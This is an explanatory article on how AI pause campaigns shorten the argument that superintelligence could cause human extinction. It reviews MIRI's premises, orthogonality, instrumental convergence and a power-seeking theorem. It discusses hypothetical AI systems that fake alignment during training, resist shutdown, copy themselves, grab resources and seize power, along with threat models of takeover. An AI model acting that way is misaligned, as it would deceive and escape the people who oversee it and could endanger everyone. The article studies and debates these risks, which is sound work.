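# How AI pause activists compressed the technical case for AI extinction risk

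## The full argument for extinction risk, and the groups that shortened it

The case for extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the argument that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists developed it over about sixty years, mostly in papers, books and long essays written for one another. Since 2023, three campaign groups, PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI, have presented a much shorter version to the public and lawmakers through web pages, flyers, briefings and slogans.

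The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. "Goal" here does not imply feelings. *The Problem*, a long statement of the argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of Berkeley, California, calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish fits this definition because it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and finds another plan if one is blocked.

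### The eight premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. People can build superintelligence, and companies are trying to.
2. Intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable system need not have humane goals.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its makers intended.
4. Nobody can read a system's goals from its insides.
5. Most goals give a system reason to seek resources and to keep itself running.
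6. A superintelligence could defeat humanity.
7. Nobody could correct the first failure.
8. Competition prevents developers from waiting until they have solved the problem.

Therefore superintelligence, if anyone builds it with methods like today's, would probably kill everyone.

MIRI supports the first premise by arguing that nothing halts AI progress at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to better than any human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer who wants a bigger machine can often just connect more chips, while the width of the birth canal has limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. Go is an unusually favorable example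 because a program can practice by playing itself millions of times, which most of science doesn't allow. But the premise requires only that AI progress has no natural stopping point at the human level, and the hardware comparison supports that.

The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not necessarily be kind. On its own, this shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. The argument that it would be dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share sub-goals such as survival and gaining resources. For example, a system that designs bridges and a system that trades shares both do worse if someone switches them off, and both do better with more computers.

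Developers could avoid all this by giving the system a good goal, but that requires solving two separate problems. Outer alignment is choosing a training objective that captures what the makers want. Inner alignment is getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than something that only coincided with it in training. MIRI illustrates the inner problem with evolution. Natural selection selected for passing on genes, but it produced creatures who crave sugar and fat, which led them to good food until they invented junk food. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Deceptive alignment is worse, because the system behaves well in training only because it expects this to serve other goals later.

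Developers also cannot tell by inspecting a neural network what it has learned or why it acts as it does, a problem called opacity. Interpretability research tries to solve this by explaining what happens inside neural networks. MIRI doubts that even good interpretability tools would be enough, because the planning ability that makes a system dangerous also makes it useful.

To support the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up to match, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. It answers that such fast thinkers would plan more and test less, as designers of space probes do,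 and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can be tested quickly. No one knows how much of two hundred years' progress they could make in that week. But the claim could hold even if they made much less, because it requires only a decisive lead in technology over people who may not know that a contest is under way.

MIRI must also show that the system would use its lead against humans. It might do so because humans need air, water, food and sunlight, which all have other uses, and because they could build a rival superintelligence. Some economists reason that the system would have grounds to trade instead, since under the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails once the stronger party gains more from taking over than from trading, just as people stopped trading with horses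 once they had cars.

Engineers usually get a new technology to work by letting it fail and fixing it. MIRI objects to using this method on AI because a system's good behaviour when it has no real chance of seizing power reveals little about how it will behave when it has one. Watching a job candidate play a board game doesn't show an employer whether the candidate would abuse power. The crucial test therefore comes when the system can already seize power, and if it fails, nobody will be left to fix it. Much of this argument depends on how quickly capability grows. If it grows in small steps, clumsy and survivable takeover attempts might come first and serve as warnings. MIRI also expects clumsy attempts, but thinks observers will take the clumsiness as proof that the behaviour is harmless.

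The last premise concerns race dynamics, in which competition pushes developers to move faster and take more risk than each would choose alone. If a cautious company stops, its less cautious rivals will carry on.

Opacity, the lack of a second try and competition add little danger of their own, but they rule out the remedies people think of first: looking inside the machine, fixing it after it goes wrong, and waiting. A campaigner can therefore leave these three points out of the argument and still seem to have a complete case until someone in the audience proposes one of those remedies.

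The number of premises also affects whether the word "probably" is justified. If each of the eight premises has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 43%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. To reach 90% with eight equally likely premises, they would need nearly 99% confidence in each. This calculation slightly overstates the confidence they need, because everyone could still die even if one premise were false. For instance, interpretability tools might reveal a bad goal without giving anyone the means to change it.

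### Where the chain came together

The oldest part of the argument is the idea of self-improving machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems, whatever their goals, would develop "drives" to preserve and improve themselves, behave rationally, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into instrumental convergence in 2012 and paired it with the orthogonality thesis. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both ideas to a wide readership, including the future founder of PauseAI.

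Burden also notes that researchers in this period assumed a superintelligence would score every possible outcome and pick the action with the best expected score. Humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave that way, and Burden leaves open whether a superintelligence would.

In Bostrom's best-known example, someone orders a machine to make paperclips, and it turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. The machine does exactly what it was told, so the mistake lies in the order. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, took over the field from 2012 and changed the problem, because developers do not write a network's goals into it. MIRI now considers the paperclip kind of accident almost impossible, because developers are too far from being able to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a wrong one.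 The premises about training and opacity took their present form in these years, later than the two that Bostrom named.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI's forerunner in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, but in 2022 he published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect failure that heavily stresses the need to succeed on the first critical try. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) *The Problem*, whose most recent evidence dates from 2024, presents much of the same material to readers outside the field and ends by calling for a worldwide halt.

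### PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, the head of a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold in May 2023 and started PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now lists organisers in thirteen countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Serbia. Maxime Fournes runs the international body. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, until their developers can prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. It mainly addresses ordinary citizens, asking them to write letters, join local groups and march.

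Its British chapter marched in London on the weekend of 21 November 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* put the crowd in the hundreds, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put it at around 1,000. One marcher told Anadolu he knew it all sounded like science fiction, but that many experts were warning of superintelligence within perhaps a year or two.

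StopAI formed in 2024 and is based in Oakland, California. It expelled co-founder Sam Kirchner in late 2025; he disappeared days later and was still missing in July 2026. The group's demands go furthest of the three. The Stop AI Proposal calls on governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently because, it argues, nobody could ever show that it is safe. It also calls on them to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The proposal would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10<sup>12</sup> arithmetic operations. A modern graphics chip performs that many operations in under a second, so the limit would outlaw almost every neural network in use. The drafters seem to have confused a total number of operations with a speed, since they justify the limit by comparing it with the operations per second of an IBM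 computer from 2011.

StopAI uses peaceful civil disobedience and hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into active protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. So far, it is better known for blocking doors. Wynd Kaufmyn, aged 69, went to jail in August 2026 for her part in a blockade of OpenAI's building in February 2025. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gives the sentence as 14 days minus time served. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury did not accept her fear for humanity as a justification for breaking the law.

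ControlAI directs its work at legislators. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the group, and Built In's company profile, *ControlAI*, gives 2023 as the founding year. ControlAI's *About Us* lists a team of nine and describes a non-profit, with legal entities in Britain and the United States, that drafts bills and makes videos. The group wants an international prohibition on developing superintelligence but does not oppose narrower AI. In September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

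ControlAI has a wide reach for such a small staff. It reports on *Superintelligent AI*, its home page as of August 2026, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. It reported on an earlier home page, *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, that its weekly newsletter had more than 200,000 readers.

### From the long form to a flyer

Five documents hold the campaigns' case in writing, at very different lengths:

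- PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a web page for general readers, as it stood in February 2026.
- A two-sided PauseAI flyer, undated, with sources from 2023.
- The Stop AI Proposal, also undated. It mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so its present text is no older than December 2024.
- ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, a shorter web page, as it stood in April 2026.
- The Compendium, from late 2024, by far the longest. Miotti and his ControlAI colleague Adam Shimi are among its authors, and in PauseAI's *Learn why AI safety matters* it heads the list of outside reading.

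The flyer is at the other extreme. On the front, PauseAI makes its case in about 150 words, not counting two quotations. It says that leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies warn that AI could end humanity. It argues that controlling AI is an unsolved problem and nobody has a serious plan, so governments should enforce a worldwide pause.

The front explicitly states only one of the eight premises, the failure of alignment, and mentions the race. It relies on expert opinion in place of the rest. On the back, PauseAI answers four common objections and includes more of the argument: a powerful AI could understand ethics without acting ethically, stopping humans from interfering would be useful for almost any goal, and an AI could design a pandemic virus and order it online. Neither side mentions opacity or the lack of a second try.

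The conclusion has changed along with the premises. MIRI argues that extinction is the outcome to expect. PauseAI argues on its flyer that ignoring such a warning would be reckless, and its web page asks who would board a plane that its engineers thought had a 14% chance of crashing. A 14% chance is ample reason not to board, but it is far too low to make a crash the outcome to expect.

Any short version of an argument leaves things out, so omission alone is not a fault. A fairer test is whether the short version is true as worded, whether its conclusion still follows, and whether someone who knows only that version can answer the first obvious objection.

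The front of the flyer is fairly accurate, with one overstatement. PauseAI counts "the CEOs of every major AI company" among those who have warned of the danger, but cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not sign. On its web page, PauseAI uses the more careful phrase "leaders of the 3 top AI labs". The call for a pause follows from a serious chance of disaster and the lack of a plan, if a worldwide pause is possible. PauseAI's reply on that point, on the back of the flyer, begins with "Maybe" and a shrug.

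The front gives no direct answer to the objection "Why would an AI want to kill anyone?" A person who had read only that side could only point to the experts, and PauseAI itself names one, Yann LeCun, who disagrees. The back has a four-sentence reply.

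## The Compendium and other long documents behind the campaigns

In late 2024, Leahy, Alfour and three colleagues tried to put the whole case for extinction risk into one document, *The Compendium*. It was written for people with no prior knowledge of AI and covered the politics of the industry as well as the technology. Although it is long, it discusses only briefly some steps missing from the campaigns' flyers.

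### Who wrote it, and for whom

Connor Leahy, the first-named author, co-founded and runs Conjecture, an AI alignment company. According to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he previously founded and led EleutherAI, the largest online community devoted to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Gabriel Alfour appeared with him as a Conjecture researcher in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), a podcast episode about the document. Chris Scammell was Conjecture's chief operating officer. The other two authors, Miotti and Shimi, were from ControlAI.

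Leahy explained the project in a November 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. He said the idea was his, but that he had recruited the others and probably hadn't written the most. He complained that the arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews, in jargon that an ordinary reader doesn't need. He also wanted to criticise companies and funders by name. He thought few people in the field were free to do this, but that he was, because his money did not depend on anyone. This somewhat overstates his independence, since a company that works on alignment has something to gain when people worry about it.

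Shortly before, ControlAI had published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan with Miotti as its lead author. A Meetup notice for a webinar about the two documents presents *The Compendium* as the larger picture behind the plan. Some of the same people were therefore describing the danger and designing the remedy at the same time. This overlap doesn't count against the argument, but it means that ControlAI was not shortening a neutral survey.

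### The order of the argument

The introduction begins by noting that human brains grew to three times the size of a chimpanzee's over a few million years, while human influence on the world more than tripled. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues then argue that AI progress now depends more on resources than on new insights. They answer doubts that AGI is possible by arguing that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence, so it can only go by AI's record of repeatedly overtaking human scores. In their view, an AI that could do everything a person does at a computer could also do AI research, and would soon become superintelligent and then something they compare to a god.

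The chapter "AI Catastrophe" explains why this would be dangerous, and the next chapter, "AI Safety", explains why nobody knows how to prevent it. The rest covers the failings of current safety work and regulation, the groups driving the race, and what readers can do.

The Compendium invites people to read its chapters in any order, because each stands alone. This is convenient for busy readers but less well suited to the argument, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Someone who reads only the chapter on catastrophe learns that a much stronger AI could do whatever it wanted with humanity, but not why it would want to do anything harmful.

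In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy gave a proper argument that people can build superintelligence. He said that intelligence has no secret ingredient. His own job as a chief executive is made up of smaller tasks, such as writing, making decisions and guessing what other people think, and ChatGPT could already do many of them. His interviewer had once decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close, and asked whether the last few per cent might again take much longer than expected. Leahy answered that if progress doubles every two years and has taken a century to reach three units, it needs only about ten more years to reach a hundred. The arithmetic is right, but he assumed that the doubling would continue to the end, which is what the interviewer was asking about.

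The chapter on the state of AI also contained some errors about hardware. It put the electricity use of the data centres that train modern AI at up to the yearly consumption of 1,000 American households. One reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as some 120,000 households. Even a single training run, for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, used roughly as much energy as 3,800 households use in a year. The Compendium had named power as the most likely obstacle to further growth, so its low figure made that obstacle look smaller than it was. Its writers promised to check the calculations.

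*The Compendium* gives two arguments for the premise about training. The first is that nobody knows what the goal should be, because cultures, religions and countries disagree about what they want. A reader suggested that developers could train an AI to follow a constitution with its own rules for settling disputes and making amendments. That is a fair answer to the disagreement, but it leaves open whether the AI would adopt the constitution, which is the subject of the second argument. *The Compendium* calls today's training methods "Whack-A-Mole" because they teach a system not to show bad behaviour without removing its cause.

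Readers argued over the evidence for this. One cited three papers, including his own, in which chatbots that refused to explain how to do something harmful would do it themselves once they had the tools. Another pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused in 85% of cases, and suspected that the weaker models had not understood the consequences. If so, the problem would shrink as models improved. The first reader agreed that some smarter models did better, but still worried about the gap between what models refused to explain and what they would do.

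The Compendium explains opacity mainly by saying that developers grow AI instead of writing it. It asserts that there will be no second try and that building such an AI would be "game over". Leahy defends this point better in the interview. He says that engineers could in principle solve alignment by trial and error if they stopped after every new model until they understood all of it, but that someone who makes explosives by mixing chemicals as fast as possible doesn't get to learn from the big mistake. The Compendium also makes an argument about the race to build AGI and describes five groups who want AGI for different reasons.

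The Compendium's summary covers the premises about goals without using the terms "orthogonality", "instrumental convergence" or "inner alignment". Traces of these ideas remain, mostly as conclusions. Leahy and colleagues write that powerful AIs would reshape the world while "indifferent to our fate", which assumes that intelligence does not bring kindness. They also write that such systems will pursue goals that diverge from ours, which is the result that the inner alignment problem is supposed to explain. One critic brought up the orthogonality thesis by name and complained that, without it, Leahy and colleagues seemed to expect an AI to abandon its instructions for no reason.

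Instrumental convergence is the most serious omission, because without it an AI that cares nothing for people might still leave them alone.

### Stronger entities control weaker ones

The Compendium argues from a difference in power. It says anyone can observe that "powerful entities control weaker ones", and that the weak can fight back only to the extent that the strong have limited power. Humans have driven many species to extinction, mostly without meaning to, and a godlike AI would have the same kind of power over humans that humans have over those animals. The Machine Learning Street Talk episode calls this "intelligence domination".

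*The Compendium* takes its numbers from chess, where players have Elo ratings. It puts the odds of an average player, rated 1,200, beating a grandmaster, rated 2,500, at one to a million, and the odds of beating the best chess program, rated 3,600, at essentially zero. These figures don't quite match the standard formula, which gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>), where d is the difference in ratings. With a gap of 1,300 points, the average player would score about one point in 1,800 games against the grandmaster. Against the program, the gap is 2,400 points and the expected score is about one in a million. The comparison still holds, because the average player would almost never beat the program.

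On this account, the danger comes from the AI's "power and autonomy" and does not require hostile intent. That answers people who dismiss the danger because they see no sign that an AI would be hostile. One reader found this rhetoric dishonest. Bank robbers want money and don't particularly wish to hurt anyone, he wrote, but nobody calls them "non-hostile but misaligned". He may be right about the wording, but looking only for hostility would still miss the danger, just as bank guards who watched only for people who hated the staff would miss robbers who wanted money.

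Leahy gave the Future of Life Institute a more vivid version. He asked listeners to imagine that the whole United States government was a single mind, smarter than everyone on the planet, and out to get them, leaving them with no defence. This version adds hostile intent, which the written argument does not rely on. Leahy then partly corrected this by adding that real governments often harm their own citizens by accident, because the system is badly designed.

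Academic philosophers divide the argument more finely. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask separately whether AI systems would seek power, whether they could get it, whether that would be a catastrophe, and whether people would build such systems anyway. The rule that the strong control the weak concerns what happens once an AI has power, and is little help in judging whether the AI would want it. The rule also doesn't establish that humans would go extinct, since the strong can control the weak in many ways. Farmers, for example, keep domestic cattle in enormous numbers, although wild cattle have died out.

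### Generals, dump trucks and chaos

The authors asked readers to tell them where the argument lost them, and plenty of readers did when the document appeared online.

One reader thought the principle was plainly false. In most countries, soldiers have weapons that no civilian agency could match, and nobody can read or edit a general's mind, yet most countries don't have constant coups. Another reader replied that "the military" is not one agent. An American general who ordered his troops to storm the Capitol would need them to obey, but they would report him instead because they would expect the plot to fail. The general is therefore weaker than he looks, and the example does not refute the principle.

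If every case in which the weak control the strong shows only that the strong were not really strong, then the principle that the strong control the weak cannot be wrong, and it cannot predict anything either. The important question is whether an AI would face any constraint like the disobedient troops that hold back the general.

Another reader took up that point. He argued that people who talk about "the AI" launching a coup imagine a billion copies of some future model as a single force, and forget that the copies would have to organise, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards, just as human plotters must. This is the best of the objections, and it drew the best replies. One was that, unlike human conspirators, copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, so they would probably share values too, and anyone could retrain all of them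 at once. Another was that most worried people instead picture one system improving itself until it can take over alone, perhaps with helpers it has built to cooperate.

Shared weights would remove much of the mistrust that ruins human plots, but they would not guarantee a common purpose. Two copies working for rival firms have the same character but opposite assignments, and whether character or assignment influences them more depends on their training.

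The same sceptic still expected AIs to gain most of the world's wealth and power, but lawfully, by acquiring rights, trading and working through existing institutions. He thought people might keep a place through custom, trade or improvements to their own minds. His opponents answered, much as MIRI does on trade, that laws protect people partly because people need one another's work, and that cheaper machines would end that need. One added that expecting AIs to obey the law even when they would gain more by breaking it assumes that someone has nearly solved alignment. By this stage they were no longer really arguing about power but about what the AIs would want, a question that the principle seemed to make unnecessary.

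The critic who brought up generals also pointed out that a small man can control an enormous dump truck from its cab, and that people might control an AI in a similar way. This objection finds the weak point in the argument, because a gap in power is dangerous only if the more powerful machine stops doing what its driver wants. The next chapter gives the authors' reasons for believing that control will fail.

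His last objection was that chess is perfectly predictable and the world is chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until they spoil any forecast, however clever the forecaster. This is true, and it counts against "essentially zero", because luck gives a weaker side some chance. Beyond that the objection is weak, because an AI would only need better forecasts than its opponents have, and chaos spoils theirs too. The starting position seems a bigger difference, since chess players begin with equal pieces and humans would begin with nearly all the factories, soldiers and power stations.

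Readers also disagreed about how far AI would be ahead of the people checking it when the gap first mattered. *The Compendium* compares people checking an advanced AI's research to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader expected something more like smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones, who had to show all their working and face tests in extreme situations. Another thought catastrophe likely with a truly godlike AI unless someone solved a very hard alignment problem, but was more hopeful the less capable the AI was. For both, the argument depends on a large jump in capability, or at least on steps too quick for the checkers to keep up.

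One critic of the animal comparison argued that as people have grown cleverer, they have also created nature reserves and begun trying to bring back the mammoth, so the same history can support the opposite conclusion. He recommended showing that superintelligence would take power away from people and might have reasons to kill them, without trying to prove that it certainly would kill them.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that draws on historical analogies, makes much the same case, but describes the newcomer that rebuilds a place to suit itself as "better organized" as well as smarter. The addition is useful because intelligence has to be organised before it becomes power, as the quarrel over coups showed.

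Several readers concluded that the document contained no detailed argument for extinction risk. One of them suggested saying so in the summary so that nobody would look for one. The authors replied that they were working on it, and that they had heard the same complaint from a number of people, much more often from very technical readers than from others. Non-technical readers may have found the analogies convincing, and may also have been less likely to know what was missing.

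### Whether to admit that it sounds crazy

One reader had tried the argument on his family and friends. They almost always assumed that an AGI would be rather like a person, cooperative and decent by default, and asked why on earth it would kill everyone. He urged the authors to admit early in the introduction that the claim sounds crazy and to promise an explanation, even if it came later.

The authors said they would consider it but were reluctant, because they thought that kind of hedging makes writers sound far more uncertain and defensive than they want to. They meant the document to be grounded and to the point, and saw no need to be defensive about claims they thought made sense and had evidence behind them.

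This confuses how a claim first sounds with how likely it is to be true. A writer who says "I know this sounds mad" acknowledges the reader's first impression without conceding that the claim is unlikely. The reader had told the writers which question people ask first, not asked them to sound less sure. That question is why a godlike AI would not care about humanity. The chapter on catastrophe raises it only at the end and leaves the answer to the next chapter.

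Their tone also drew complaints. One reader objected to the phrase "machines of hateful competition" because, as the authors themselves argued, indifference was likelier and would be enough for extinction. He also disliked a passage on the triumph of evil, because he thought newcomers would take it to mean that AI developers intended harm, and would stop reading. The authors said that the prologue was deliberately combative and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off.

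A longer dispute concerned the opening scene, which is set millions of years in the past. A reader warned that it would lose the Americans who reject evolution, whom he estimated at roughly 40%. Some replied that people can tell when a writer has picked arguments for effect and doesn't personally rely on them. Others wanted several compendiums for different audiences, each using only true arguments that its audience could accept. A former creationist doubted that cutting the evolution would help, because most religious conservatives deny that human extinction is possible. He thought other groups should try to persuade them, and mentioned that PauseAI's American branch had begun to approach religious organisations.

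The ending troubled some sympathetic readers as well. The document describes the greatest danger in history, says most people working on it are going about it wrongly, and then suggests posting on Twitter and talking to friends. One author explained that they had written a section on how such small acts would add up to preventing extinction, but cut it at the last minute because they couldn't get the point across in time.

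### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that PauseAI recommends. They make much the same argument in a different order. After a chapter on what intelligence has done for humans, they describe how developers grow an AI, how it comes to want things, and why it would not want what its trainers intended. They then consider what such an AI would prefer to a world with people in it. Their version of the capability gap comes next, in a chapter called "We'd Lose". The middle of the book is a story in which one AI takes over. In the last part, they explain why the engineering is so hard, compare the field to alchemy, and call for a worldwide halt.

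Readers of the book therefore learn why an AI might turn against them before they learn that it would win, whereas *The Compendium* presents these points in the opposite order. The book's order suits the doubting relatives much better.

Yudkowsky and Soares also kept the argument in each chapter of their book short by moving material to a website, which they refer readers to. Each chapter has its own page there, with common objections and longer technical discussion.

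The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the scariest book of the year. The reviewer skips the usual remarks about the authors and the cultural moment because, with a claim like this, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. The magazine's readers focused on the capability gap. One reasoned from the speed of electronics, as MIRI does, and found it easy to see how millions of digital Einsteins could outsmart humanity. A hostile reader replied that he was only repeating the book, and that intelligence is very useful but doesn't work by magic. They disagree about how intelligence would turn into power, and the speed of electronics doesn't settle that, because a digital Einstein would still need somebody or something to act for him.

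Other sceptics accepted the danger for the sake of argument but criticised the proposed remedy. One predicted that if the United States and China signed a treaty on large data centres, both would cheat and build hidden ones. He added that some advances need little computing power. Developers had made the reasoning models of early 2025 mostly by further training existing models, so a limit on large clusters could miss much of the progress Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

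## "An AI could have any goal": orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*The Compendium* mostly skips the question of why an AI would turn on people, but PauseAI addresses it on its web page. It writes, "An AI could have any goal", and then names three things an AI would seek whatever its goal was. In these few sentences, PauseAI compresses two philosophical theses and states them with less caution than the originals.

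### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom hedged the claim with the words "in principle" and "more or less".

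Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether a silly one or one that respects humans. It also doesn't estimate how likely such a machine is to have any given character.

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple machine has no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take the phrase to mean that Bostrom was describing what is typically possible, not an infallible principle. Their own counterexamples depend on the AI's surroundings.

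Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily discover what is right and then do it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire, supports this, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if every fully rational being would see the moral truth and obey it, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. That may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

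### Sub-goals that serve almost any goal

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, began with Steve Omohundro's "drives". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used a chess robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, since all of this would help it play more or better chess.

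Omohundro later shortened the argument himself. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people's plans go better if they do. He argued instead that certain sub-goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: surviving, keeping its present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

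Bostrom allows exceptions to these too. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any single copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise believable. It might find that expansion isn't worthwhile when rivals of similar strength have already taken the available resources, though Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would affect the argument. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. Bales and colleagues report an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might refuse to improve itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals.

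Even an AI with a modest goal could keep using resources indefinitely. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds a little certainty, so the machine never has a reason to stop if using the resources has no downside and it has no better use for them.

### A robot, a button and three rooms

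These arguments rest on examples, which critics can suspect were picked to fit. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) counted goals instead.

A robot stands at a junction. It can press a button that shuts it down for good, or it can go down a corridor to a kitchen, a workshop or a library and stay in whichever room it picks. There are therefore four possible endings. The robot's goal is a score for each ending, and nothing that happens on the way affects the score.

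Suppose the four scores are 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four endings, and each way is a different goal. Whichever goal it has, the robot should head for the ending that scores 10.

| Ending that scores 10 | Number of goals | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Press the button |
| Kitchen | 6 | Take the corridor |
| Workshop | 6 | Take the corridor |
| Library | 6 | Take the corridor |

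The robot would take the corridor under 18 of the 24 goals, although none of them includes survival. This is because three of the four outcomes it might rank highest are at the end of the corridor, and it has to stay on to reach them. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would take the corridor under 99% of the goals.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping scores. If a goal makes the button the best choice, swapping the scores of shutdown and the kitchen makes the corridor the best choice. Every goal that favours the button therefore has a partner that favours the corridor, so at least as many goals favour the corridor as favour the button. Their main theorem extends this to larger problems. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single state that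 the agent can never leave, so usually fewer goals favour it than favour staying on. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding the ghosts still tends to be the best play if the scoring rule changes but the maze and the ghosts stay the same. A living player can reach thousands of outcomes, while a dead one can reach only "game over".

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in. The agent must also behave optimally and care only about its average reward in the very long run, so delays don't matter to it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems usually see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal. Turner has since come to think the focus on optimal behaviour is misleading.

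The paper also warns that the option that gives an agent more power isn't always the better one for most goals. In one example, one route keeps three endings open and another leads to only two of them. The first gives the agent more power by the paper's measure, but the second is better for two-thirds of goals, because the agent usually wants one of those two endings and the first route takes longer to reach them.

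The robot in the corridor also takes nothing from anyone. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when a power-seeking agent would take power from others, and that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem gives good support to the claim that most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it stays switched on, but much less to the claim that most goals lead to the end of humanity.

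### From "any goal" to "most goals"

PauseAI writes that an AI could have any goal, such as calculating pi, curing cancer or improving itself, "depending on how it's trained and prompted". PauseAI never uses the word "orthogonality", and readers are probably better off without it. The word "could" keeps Bostrom's meaning, since he was also describing a possibility.

The shortened version on the web page drops the connection with intelligence. Bostrom's thesis is a reply to people who expect a very clever machine to have good values, but a reader of the page learns only that goals vary. The page doesn't include an answer for a friend who asks whether such a clever machine would know better. PauseAI does answer this on the back of its flyer, where it points out that an AI could understand ethics without acting ethically.

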